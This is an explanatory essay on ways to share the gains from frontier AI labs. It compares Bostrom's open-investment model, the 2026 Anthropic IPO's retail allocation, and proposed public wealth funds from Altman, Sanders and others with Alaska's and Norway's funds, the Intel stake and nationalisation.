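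AI could still differ from the innovations Nordhaus studied, because users' large share of the gains depended on competitors catching up. Competitors in AI are catching up at the moment. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, four months could become a decisive lead. A lab with that lead might also use its best system to run its own businesses instead of selling access to rivals.

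Customers already pay extra for the best models. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending.

People also need an income to benefit from low prices. Someone who loses a $50,000 salary and gains a free assistant may be much worse off, even if the assistant would once have been extremely valuable. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that electricity reached people unevenly. Most American farms had no electricity until after 1935, when the federal government began lending money for rural lines that private companies considered unprofitable.

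The argument that users benefit from low prices is also in some tension with the argument that waiting leaves a larger total to share. If competition passes nearly all the gains to users, the lab may have little profit left to share and may struggle to pay for its data centres. If the lab earns enough to make enormous gifts, competition has probably left users with a smaller part of the gains. A lab in a very large market could do some of both, but it cannot promise the full benefit of each.

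### Whether "later" would ever come

Altman and Pachocki's plan gives no date, amount or mechanism for the "meaningful share". OpenAI expects to spend more than it earns through 2030, so it could say for years that it is not ready to share. A lab could answer this objection by naming the profit level at which it will start sharing, but that would be an early commitment, which it would have to explain to investors.

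Success might even delay outsiders' chance to buy shares. Altman told OpenAI employees that the faster self-improving AI seemed to be approaching, the more "advantageous" it could be to delay an IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO*. He also said that needing money to build data centres could bring the listing forward.

Every lab can also say that it must stay ahead because its rivals are less careful, but they cannot all be right. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put more emphasis on safety, which added another competitor. The argument also sets no limit on how much a lab should raise, because whatever it raises gives its rivals a reason to raise more. To accept this argument from a lab, outsiders would need evidence that it behaves better than whichever company would take its place.

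A more serious problem is that each sale of shares adds owners who have paid for the future profits. If Anthropic later gave away 10% of its value, buyers in its IPO would lose a tenth of what they had bought. If it had committed to the gift before the IPO, they would have paid roughly 10% less, and most of the cost would have fallen on the earlier owners. At Anthropic's first-day trading value of $2 trillion, a 10% gift would cost $200 billion. Shareholders who had not been warned would have good reason to fight it.

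At Anthropic, investors who opposed sharing would probably lose if the founders wanted it. The founders can outvote the other shareholders on many matters, and the company warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But the same votes would help the founders keep what they have if they changed their minds. They have pledged to give away much of their own wealth. However, the company tells investors it "cannot assure" them that it will achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

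Raising money on ordinary terms can also weaken the rules that would make a lab share later. OpenAI's old operating agreement required its for-profit company to put the charitable mission above everything else. In 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition opposed to OpenAI's reorganisation, argued that directors of the new company would have no duty to put the mission before investors' interests. OpenAI replied that the mission would still guide safety decisions. But the old duty also applied to decisions that may have nothing to do with safety, such as who receives the profits.

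### Evidence that would support raising capital first

The case for waiting depends on a lab being able to raise far more money on ordinary terms than it could after promising to share. If investors would pay only 5% less for each share, the lab could make up the difference by selling about 5% more shares. The extra money would also have to improve the lab's position, which it won't if competitors respond by raising just as much.

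If a rival or a government adopted a costly precaution because a leading lab had shown it was workable, that would be evidence of the lab's influence. Meetings with ministers would be much weaker evidence. To support the claim about cheap use, prices would have to keep falling for the best models as well as those competitors have already copied, and people would need enough income to benefit.

Supporters also need examples of owners who gave up much of their profits or power after succeeding, when nobody could have forced them to. The free version of ChatGPT is weak evidence of this because it also helps OpenAI find paying customers.

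## The case for selling shares to as many people as possible

People who buy shares in a lab before it succeeds own part of whatever it later earns, so they don't have to rely on its generosity. Because the lab is paid for the shares, supporters of wide ownership think it can raise capital and share its gains in the same transaction.

Selling shares is a weaker kind of sharing than a windfall clause, because someone who pays $83 for a share worth $83 gains only if the lab does better than the market expected. But a sale at a fair price costs the existing shareholders almost nothing, so a lab can do it without becoming less attractive to investors than its rivals.

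### How Open Global Investment would work

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under ordinary corporate law, with shares that people, funds and governments anywhere in the world can buy. He thinks the present situation already resembles this, since Alphabet and Meta are listed companies. He argues partly for opening the labs to more investors and partly against plans, such as nationalisation, that would shut investors out.

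His most detailed example is an American company called AGI Corp, which lists on a stock exchange and tries to spread its shares widely. Shares of every class carry a claim on profits. In his illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might sell Class B and Class C shares only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and might allot Class C shares to founders and other key parties.

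If AGI Corp had 10 billion Class A shares and 10 million Class C shares, the Class C holders would own 0.1% of the company and have half the votes. Bostrom would like many people to hold both kinds of share, but a company could adopt his share classes without distributing the shares that widely.

The American government would supervise AGI Corp closely. It could ban a product, stop work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, or vet technical staff. It might place officials inside the company, because ordinary rule-making could be too slow if AI improved very quickly. But it would promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% per country.

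Investors would have to believe these promises. Bostrom suggests writing them into treaties and putting some data centres abroad, where other countries could seize them if the United States broke its word. He also considers giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed messages from four, any six of those countries could shut the machines down by withholding their messages. An American government seems unlikely to accept this for technology it considered vital to its security. Without it, foreign shareholders would depend mainly on American courts and on the country's wish to keep attracting investment.

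Bostrom does not take a position on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company could slow down for safety without losing a race, especially if the government held back its competitors. Several companies would compete on price, and investors could protect themselves by buying a few shares in every leading lab, so that they would profit whichever one won.

### Comparison with government projects

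Bostrom compares his plan with three kinds of government project. One is a national effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. Another is a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member countries fund and run together. The third is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that built a satellite network and gave governments votes largely according to how much they invested in the system and used it.

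| Model | Owners | Source of money | Main weakness, on Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Its taxpayers | Leaves out other countries and may concentrate power in the security services |
| CERN | Member governments | Their taxpayers | Slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat | Member governments | Governments expecting a return | Needs a treaty and has no private owners who would resist a seizure |
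| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Investors | Gives little to people without savings |

A large part of the argument is that selling shares would be more feasible than putting AGI under government or international control. Labs and their investors would probably fight a plan that took AGI away from them, and a treaty could take years. Governments would also have to find the money that private investors already provide. An open company would use long-established laws on property and shareholders' rights, which Bostrom thinks may be more reliable than rules written specially for AGI.

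He also argues that selling shares widely would be fairer than a national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Giving every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing would produce a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

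Nationalisation excludes more people than open investment, but open investment gives much more to the rich. If nationalisation gave every American an equal stake, any 1% of the world's population could own at most about 24% of the project. The richest 1% now own almost half of the world's wealth and probably an even larger part of its shares. Neither approach gives anything directly to people outside the United States who have no savings.

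Open investment might still make an American lead less threatening to other countries. If the United States built AGI in a secret government programme, China could compete with it or try to sabotage it, but could not buy a share. Shares in AGI Corp would give Chinese investors some of the profits and a few votes. Bostrom particularly emphasises investment by powerful people, who would lose their own money if a government seized the company. He accepts that open investment would not persuade rival countries to give up their own AI programmes today, but thinks it could make those programmes smaller or less urgent.

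However, foreign shareholders in a lab might not get access to its AI. The American government could forbid exports of the best systems, and those shareholders would then collect dividends from technology that might give the United States a large military advantage. The government already restricts foreign ownership of defence companies. If AGI becomes central to national security, it will have more reason to restrict foreign ownership of AI labs too, even as other countries have more reason to want a stake.

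Wide ownership also carries a risk at home. Bostrom hopes that influential shareholders would oppose nationalisation and punitive taxes, but they might also oppose an expensive safety rule or a pause in development that threatened their savings. Millions of small shareholders could make such measures unpopular with voters too.

### Why an IPO might serve two purposes

In 2025 several leading labs could still raise enough money without an IPO, and they had good reasons to avoid one. A listed company has to publish information that competitors can use, and outside shareholders may challenge its founders. But Bostrom expected that fewer private investors would have enough money as labs' needs rose into the hundreds of billions. On this view, the need for capital eventually pushes labs to offer shares to the public, even if they have no interest in sharing ownership.

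Raising money and spreading ownership can still conflict. A higher price brings in more money for each share, but leaves less profit for the buyers. Selling to a few hundred large funds is also simpler than selling to millions of savers. And if one member of the public later sells some of her shares to another, ownership spreads further but the lab raises no money.

A company may reserve shares for small investors for reasons other than spreading ownership. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst at the data company PitchBook who described these investors' money as "less sensitive to price". If that is right, including them could help a company sell its shares at a higher price.

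### How far the 2026 listings spread ownership

Anthropic planned to sell up to 20% of its offering to small investors, depending on demand. The usual proportion is 5% to 10%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Reserving Up to 20% of Its IPO for Retail Investors* (2026). If small investors received the full 20%, they bought 196 million shares for about $16.3 billion.

But 20% of the offering is a much smaller part of the company. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the deal, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), so the 980 million it offered were about 7% of the company, and small investors bought at most 1.5%. The figure of a little over 5% for the whole offering is lower because it also counts employees' options, unvested shares and shares set aside for future grants in the company's total, as the $1.5 trillion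 valuation does. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

In June, SpaceX sold an even smaller part of itself, about 4%. It raised about $75 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and was worth $1.77 trillion at listing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The gap between the two companies' percentages is narrower if SpaceX's valuation also included shares it had not yet issued.

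Both companies raised record sums by selling very small stakes. Their high valuations meant that neither needed to sell more, which limited how far ownership spread. For the public to own half of Anthropic at the offer price, buyers would have needed about $550 billion. All US IPOs together raise less than $50 billion in a typical year.

Small investors could apply for shares in 15 countries, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets* lists as:

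- the United States and Canada
- the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland
- Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden
- Australia and Japan

These countries are all rich, and together they have about a tenth of the world's population. That is more than twice as many people as a purely American project would include, but far fewer than Bostrom had in mind. China and India were not on the list, nor was any country in Africa or Latin America. Most of the listed countries are American allies, so the offer did little to give rival powers a stake.

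IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO* warned that even in those countries, people who applied might get no shares. Applicants in the United States had to go through one of six brokers. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and bankers told them that existing backers would have priority. Companies that do business with Anthropic, including Nvidia and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a separate sale, which was more than all small investors together could have received.

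Everyone else had to wait for trading to begin. Indian investors could buy then if they had access to American shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the first trades were at $111.50 and that the price fell to $97.17 by the end of the day. By then, people who received shares in the offering had gained 17%, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 13%.

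Many people will own a little of Anthropic without choosing to, through pensions and funds that track a stock market index. One firm estimated that index funds would seek to buy about 28% of the shares on offer, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Owning shares through funds spreads the profits to more people, but the fund managers usually cast the votes. The three largest, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies, according to research that Bostrom cites.

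### Gains made before the public could buy

By the time Anthropic listed, its earlier investors had made very large profits. The table uses share prices from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), which adjusts them for a later share split.

| Date of sale | Price per share | Value of the company | What $1,000 of shares was worth at the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion | $5,890 |
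| February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion | $3,200 |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $965 billion | $1,410 |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $83.00 | about $1.5 trillion | $1,000 |

Anthropic's value rose by about $1.3 trillion in the 14 months before the IPO, an increase equal to 88% of its value at the offer price. Its investors gained less than this because the company also issued billions of new shares, some of them for cash. The value of each share grew about sixfold, while the value of the whole company grew about eightfold.

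An investor who bought in September 2025 had gained $83.07 a share by the end of the first day of trading. Of this, $68.90, or 83%, came before the IPO. People who received shares at the offer price also gained the other $14.17, but anyone who had to buy on the stock exchange missed most or all of it.

Most savers could not have bought shares earlier. American rules have generally limited private share sales to institutions and people with high incomes or at least $1 million, not counting their home. Savers could own a small part of Anthropic indirectly by buying shares in Amazon or Alphabet, which both had large stakes in it, but they were mostly buying a share of an online shopping or advertising business.

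Public buyers may not be too late. Early investors took a bigger risk, and the largest gains could still be ahead if AI comes to do most human work. But Anthropic would have to be worth about $9 trillion for its shares to rise sixfold again. Buyers could also lose a lot of money. IBTimes Australia cites an analysis of the ten largest American IPOs since 2006, which found that the shares fell on average to 32% below the offer price at some point in their first year.

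Labs could sell shares to the public earlier by listing while they are smaller. Savers would then get more of the gains from labs that succeed, but also more of the losses from labs that fail.

### Who owns shares at all

Opening an IPO to everyone helps only those who have money to invest. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts, and 21% owned some directly. The Federal Reserve separately estimates that the wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly 90% of shares by value, while the poorer half hold about 1%. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans alone own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares, compared with about 35% of its total wealth.

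If Americans had bought all of Anthropic's offering in these proportions, the poorer half of households would have received about $800 million of the $81.3 billion, or roughly $12 per household.

Share ownership is less common in many other countries. In India, just under 10% of households had money in shares, funds or similar investments in 2025, according to a survey by the market regulator, SEBI. Most Indians would probably have owned no part of Anthropic even if the company had invited them to apply.

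For people who do have savings, AI shares could work as insurance. If AI took their jobs, the companies that made it might be earning much more, and gains on the shares would replace some of the lost wages. But someone who wanted to replace a $50,000 salary by spending 4% of their investments each year would need $1.25 million. Even if AI shares rose tenfold, they would have to buy $125,000 of them now. The median American family that owned any shares in 2022 had about $52,000 worth, and it would be reckless to put all of that into a few AI companies.

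### Founders, early investors and people without savings

Some critics object that opening AI labs to more investors would legitimise the fortunes of the wrong people, the founders and early backers who they think made the world more dangerous by starting a race. Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept shares worth more than $18 billion after the IPO, according to Business Today. Together they kept at least $126 billion, nearly eight times the most that small investors could have bought in the offering.

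Bostrom has replied that these people invested their time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He thinks moral criticism may be a better response to those who behaved badly. His plan would also allow higher taxes on enormous fortunes, though not rates close to 100%. He gave the example of an extra 10% tax on income or capital gains above $1 trillion, but each Anthropic founder's stake is only about a fiftieth of that, so a tax that affected them would have to start much lower. It would also have to come from a government that had promised investors not to tax AI companies punitively.

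He argues that the realistic alternatives would be worse for people without savings, who would have even less influence over a secret American project or a company with only private investors. He adds that governments would tax some of the profits, and that charities, religious organisations and public funds could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them. This is a fair defence of selling shares compared with those two alternatives, but a weaker one compared with giving people shares for free.

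Bostrom would like nonprofits to own a significant part of any AGI company, and Anthropic has done something similar. It has issued about 847 million shares, or just under 5% of the company, to a public benefit subsidiary, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). This is more than four times what small investors could have bought. Its board may add up to another 2% each time the share price rises by half. People could benefit from these shares without having any savings, but they would have no claim of their own because Anthropic owns the subsidiary.

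Governments could give their citizens a firmer claim by buying shares for them, but 1% of Anthropic cost about $15 billion at the offer price. Many poor countries' governments spend less than that in a whole year.

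## The case for giving the public a stake through the state

A government can get shares in AI companies without buying them, by persuading the companies to donate them or by making the companies pay a tax in shares. It can then put the shares in a public wealth fund, which would pay citizens, including those with no savings to invest. Citizens would have a firmer claim on such a fund than on a lab's generosity, because they can vote out a government that cuts their payments.

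The idea appeals to people who agree on little else. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke count Altman, Donald Trump, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and California's governor Gavin Newsom among its supporters. Their proposals differ enormously in size, and several have barely been set out in writing.

### The proposals side by side

OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026 that called for a fund to give every American citizen a stake in growth from AI. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to "seed" the fund, which could also invest in companies that merely use AI, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

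The Financial Times reported a more specific offer in July. Altman had suggested to the Trump administration that OpenAI hand over 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation. He wanted the other big American AI companies to give 5% as well, so that none would lose ground by giving alone. Those companies had not said whether they would take part, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

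Sanders wants ten times as much, and introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-off 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue (the threshold is from Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*). Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation. They would vote the shares and try to block decisions that harm the public. Sanders' office estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

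The $7 trillion figure looks high. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion, and half of that is less than $4 trillion. Adding Microsoft and Nvidia would let the fund reach $7 trillion, but only if it got half of each whole company. Alphabet and Microsoft make much of their money from advertising and ordinary software, which the bill would separate from AI before the public received its stake.

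Trump has described public ownership of AI companies as "a beautiful thing" but has not proposed a percentage. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for it existed when Trump raised the idea in June. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The term means giving people assets before the gains arrive, instead of taxing the winners afterwards. In late November Trump said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia didn't need the government's help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

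Newsom called on 26 June for a national fund that would take "a major stake in the new economy", WTOP News reported in *Newsom urges a national ‘billionaires’ tax’ while fighting one in California* (2026). He did not say how large the stake would be or how the fund would get it. The fund's income would support workers who lose their jobs to automation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026).

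When Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, Elon Musk replied that the company should give the shares directly to the public instead. The next day he promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National calculated that the gift would be worth about $10.7 billion, based on about 73 million children and a price of $146.03 a share. Musk gave no details, but he could distribute the shares through Trump Accounts, a new federal program of investment accounts for children.

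| Proposal | Size | Source of the shares | Who would hold them | Who would be paid | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper, April 2026 | Not stated | For government and AI companies to agree | A public wealth fund | Every US citizen | Discussion paper |
| Altman's offer, July 2026 | 5% of OpenAI, and of each large rival if they agree | Gifts from the companies | A government fund modelled on Alaska's | Citizens and the government | Early talks; probably needs an act of Congress |
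| Sanders | 50% of the largest AI companies | A one-off tax paid in shares | A fund under a seven-member commission | Everyone in America | Bill before Congress |
| Trump | Not stated | Gifts or negotiated deals | Not stated | "The American people", by a route he has not specified | No bill |
| Newsom | "A major stake" | Not stated | A national public equity fund | Mainly displaced workers | Published essay |
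| Musk | One SpaceX share per child | Musk, on his own account | The children | The children | Personal pledge |

Sanders's bill is the only one of these proposals with a legal text, and it would be hard to pass. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warned in August that companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A court might have to decide whether taking half of a company's shares is a tax or a seizure of property for which the government must pay.

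Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where they have 56 seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump could also veto anything they passed.

### How Alaska's and Norway's funds work

Altman has cited the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into the fund, which invests in shares, bonds and other assets. The state may not spend the principal (the money it has paid in) unless voters change the constitution. Investment earnings go into a separate account, which the legislature can spend from with an ordinary majority.

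State law now limits the yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, so one good year in the stock market does not cause a jump in spending. The constitution protects the fund's principal but leaves the dividend to politicians, who fight over how to split the withdrawal between dividends and public services. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the legislature has since set the amount each year instead of following the old formula. Each eligible Alaskan received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

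Norway puts the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund, including taxes on oil companies, income from the state's direct stakes in oil fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company that is two-thirds state-owned. Parliament transfers some money back each year to pay for public services, and citizens receive no direct payments. Under a 2001 guideline, these transfers should roughly match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now puts at 3%. At that rate the fund, which Hill and Menke value at $2.2 trillion, can provide about $66 billion a year, or nearly $12,000 per Norwegian.

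The guideline is a political agreement that Norway's parliament could abandon. The Hoover Institution considers Canada's public pension fund better protected, because its board chooses the managers and investments, and because changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. A US fund that Congress created by ordinary law would lack this protection, since the next Congress could pass another law to spend the money.

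These funds also differ from the AI proposals in where their money comes from. Alaska and Norway have received oil income for decades and spread it over thousands of investments, so one company's collapse hardly matters. An AI fund would start with shares, delivered all at once, in a few companies that would probably rise and fall together. It could sell most of them and diversify, as OpenAI's April paper suggests. But if the purpose is to give people part of an enormous success in AI, selling early would mean missing much of it.

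### What a household would receive

The figures below assume that a fund pays out 5% of its value each year, the rate in both Alaska's law and Sanders's plan, and that there are about 133 million American households. The middle row uses Hill and Menke's estimate that 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth roughly $800 billion.

| Fund | Total value | Value per household | Payment per household per year |
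|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $320 | $16 |
| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $6,015 | $301 |
| Sanders's fund, on his estimate | $7 trillion | $52,600 | $2,630 |

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake in the company would pay $23.50 a year instead of $16. Even the six-company fund would replace only 0.6% of a lost $50,000 salary. If the fund instead paid only workers whom AI had displaced, and there were 10 million of them, each would get $4,000 a year.

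For a 5% stake to pay each household $10,000 a year, the fund would need $26.6 trillion, and the six companies would have to be worth $532 trillion, about 33 times as much as today and several times the value of all the world's listed shares. Supporters could reply that AI able to do most human work might justify such valuations, but the present shareholders would then keep the other 95% while many people had no wages.

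The fund would also need cash to pay out. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, and the large listed companies pay dividends of around 1% of their share price or less. So the fund would have to sell some shares every year, and it would shrink if prices rose by less than it paid out.

Hill and Menke criticise Altman's fund as a one-off gift that the government would use up. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over a decade, or about $10,500 per household, but have no shares left. A fund that paid out 5% a year under the same conditions would give each household about $3,700 over the decade and still own $1.2 trillion of shares at the end.

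They would rather have the government borrow $24 trillion over ten years by selling bonds and invest it in funds that track the whole American stock market. They expect shares to return 10% a year and the bonds to cost 4.5%, leaving about $21 trillion after the government repays what it borrowed. But this estimate appears to leave out much of the interest on the bonds. At those rates, with equal monthly purchases, the shares would grow to about $41 trillion and the debt to about $30 trillion, so the surplus would be closer to $11 trillion. Taxpayers would also bear the risk of a long slump in share prices, which they would not bear if the shares were donated.

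Sanders's office says that if AI companies fell in value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but households that had come to rely on the dividend would still lose income. Prospect raises the possibility that the state would be accepting a stake in "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions".

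### Whether an owner can also be a regulator

A government that owned part of the AI companies would also write their rules, buy their products and police their mergers. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that a large shareholding would push the government to remove regulations and suppress competition. If Nvidia's value doubled, the fund's stake in it would too, so the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

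Voters might develop the same interest. Suppose a pause in AI development cut the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by a fifth. The fund would lose $1.4 trillion, and at a 5% payout each person's dividend would fall by about $200 a year. A politician who favoured the pause would have to defend that loss at the next election, even if the pause prevented something much worse.

However, the US government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes them. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, while a 5% share of what remains after tax is only about 4% of pre-tax profit. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post critical of Altman's offer, acknowledges that governments often restrict things they make money from. Britain taxes fossil fuels heavily but has promoted electric cars, and cigarettes are highly taxed and tightly controlled.

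Norway used generous tax breaks to move nearly all new car sales to electric vehicles, but it still issues licences to look for more oil, most of which it exports. The state was willing to reduce oil use at home but much less willing to give up the income from foreign customers. An American AI fund might similarly lead the government to set strict rules for AI products at home while worrying less about what the companies sell abroad.

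Shares might also give the government a conflict of interest that taxes do not. A company that makes no profit pays little corporate tax, so a costly safety rule might not affect tax revenue for years, but the company's share price could fall the day the government announced the rule.

The opposite argument is that ownership would give the state leverage. Sanders's commission could use half of the shares to reject directors or oppose a dangerous product. A 5% stake would give the state very little leverage, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI, where ordinary shareholders cannot choose most of the board. The government already has stronger tools. Without owning shares in either company, it delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily restrict its most advanced models, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

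### What happened at Intel

The chipmaker Intel is the best American precedent for the government taking a large stake in a healthy technology company. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, by Trump's account, he suggested that Intel give the government 10% of the company, and Tan agreed (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*).

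The government received about 9.9% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. (Reports that put the price at $11.1 billion include $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had received earlier.) The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It may buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. By July 2026, Artvoice reported, the stake was worth $67 billion, or about $500 per American household, but the deal did not provide for any payments to households.

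Critics see Intel as a warning about favouritism, because Trump went from demanding its chief executive's resignation to promoting the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* notes that he regularly claims credit for the rise in its share price. But the administration had other reasons to support Intel, since it wants more chips made in the United States. Intel also needs far less safety regulation than a frontier lab, so the deal is a poor test of whether a government shareholder would enforce safety rules that lowered the value of its stake.

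The government had power over Intel before it took a stake. The president could attack the chief executive in public, and his administration controlled grants that the company was counting on. The shares brought the government a large profit but no obvious increase in control. By contrast, the "golden share" it took in U.S. Steel in 2025 let it veto plant closures and some other decisions but gave it no part of the profits.

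Intel was one of many deals. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* says that when the White House realised it would need Congress to create one, it began building a portfolio deal by deal. By November 2026, Cato had counted 41 companies in which the government had acquired or announced a stake, although 22 of the deals had only been announced.

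The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, objects that the government now has a financial stake in some of the companies it regulates. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would win a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. If every large lab gave the government the same percentage stake, the government would have less reason to prefer one lab over another, but might still favour all of them over smaller companies or free models.

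Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests keeping the stake passive. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI would hold the shares, with few or no votes, and the companies would get no protection from safety rules or competition law. This should reduce the conflict of interest, but the government would give up any leverage from the shares. A president could still count the fund's gains as a personal success. This arrangement would suit someone who wants the public to have money from AI and expects ordinary law to control it. Sanders wants the votes as well, because he thinks the public must be able to slow AI down.

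### Whether 5% is a cheap way to buy favour

Altman made his offer when politicians were considering much more expensive measures. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls it a bad bargain that would link the welfare of people who lose their jobs to the profits of the companies responsible. It argues for stronger regulation and a better safety net instead. Kalash is more sympathetic and thinks a small stake could serve as "political insurance" and might cost a company less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

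Whether the gift is worth the cost to shareholders depends on what the company expects to avoid. Suppose a plan like Sanders's would cost OpenAI's shareholders half of their stake. Giving away 5% would pay for itself if it made such a law about ten percentage points less likely. For a safety law that lowered the company's value by 20%, the reduction would have to be roughly 25 points. So the offer makes more sense as protection against a large compulsory transfer than as a way of avoiding ordinary safety rules, though it might help with both.

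Shares given for selfish reasons would still have value to the public, and a company that gained politically from its gift would have a reason to keep its word. The danger is that politicians treat the 5% as full compensation for whatever AI does later. They could reduce that danger by accepting the shares without promising anything in return, but OpenAI might not offer the shares on those terms.

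Opponents of Sanders's plan worry more about driving companies away. Policy analysts told The Center Square that the plan would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and lead them to move abroad. If the tax were levied only once, it would take half of what existing shareholders own but would not reduce the returns on later investments. But investors who had just watched the government take half of a company might worry that it would do so again, and they would probably pay less for new shares.

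### Full public ownership

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would go further if investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should then take over the labs and keep their useful work going. They think the labs may never make lasting profits, because each model is expensive to train, becomes outdated within months and faces competitors that give similar models away.

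The research would move to something like the national laboratories, under congressional supervision. Local or regional utilities would run the computing and charge for it, as many public utilities do for water and electricity. Staff would earn civil service pay, and executives and investors would not get large exit payouts. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also expect this to reduce computing use, since two public labs would not need to train ever larger models to impress investors.

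Public ownership avoids one problem with a wealth fund, because nobody would profit from a rising share price. But the government would still be regulating itself, and it would control the models directly. Kalash worries that the government could use nationalised AI for surveillance or to promote its own views. Schneier and Nathan Sanders rely on democratic supervision to prevent this, but such supervision requires a Congress that is willing and able to oppose the president.

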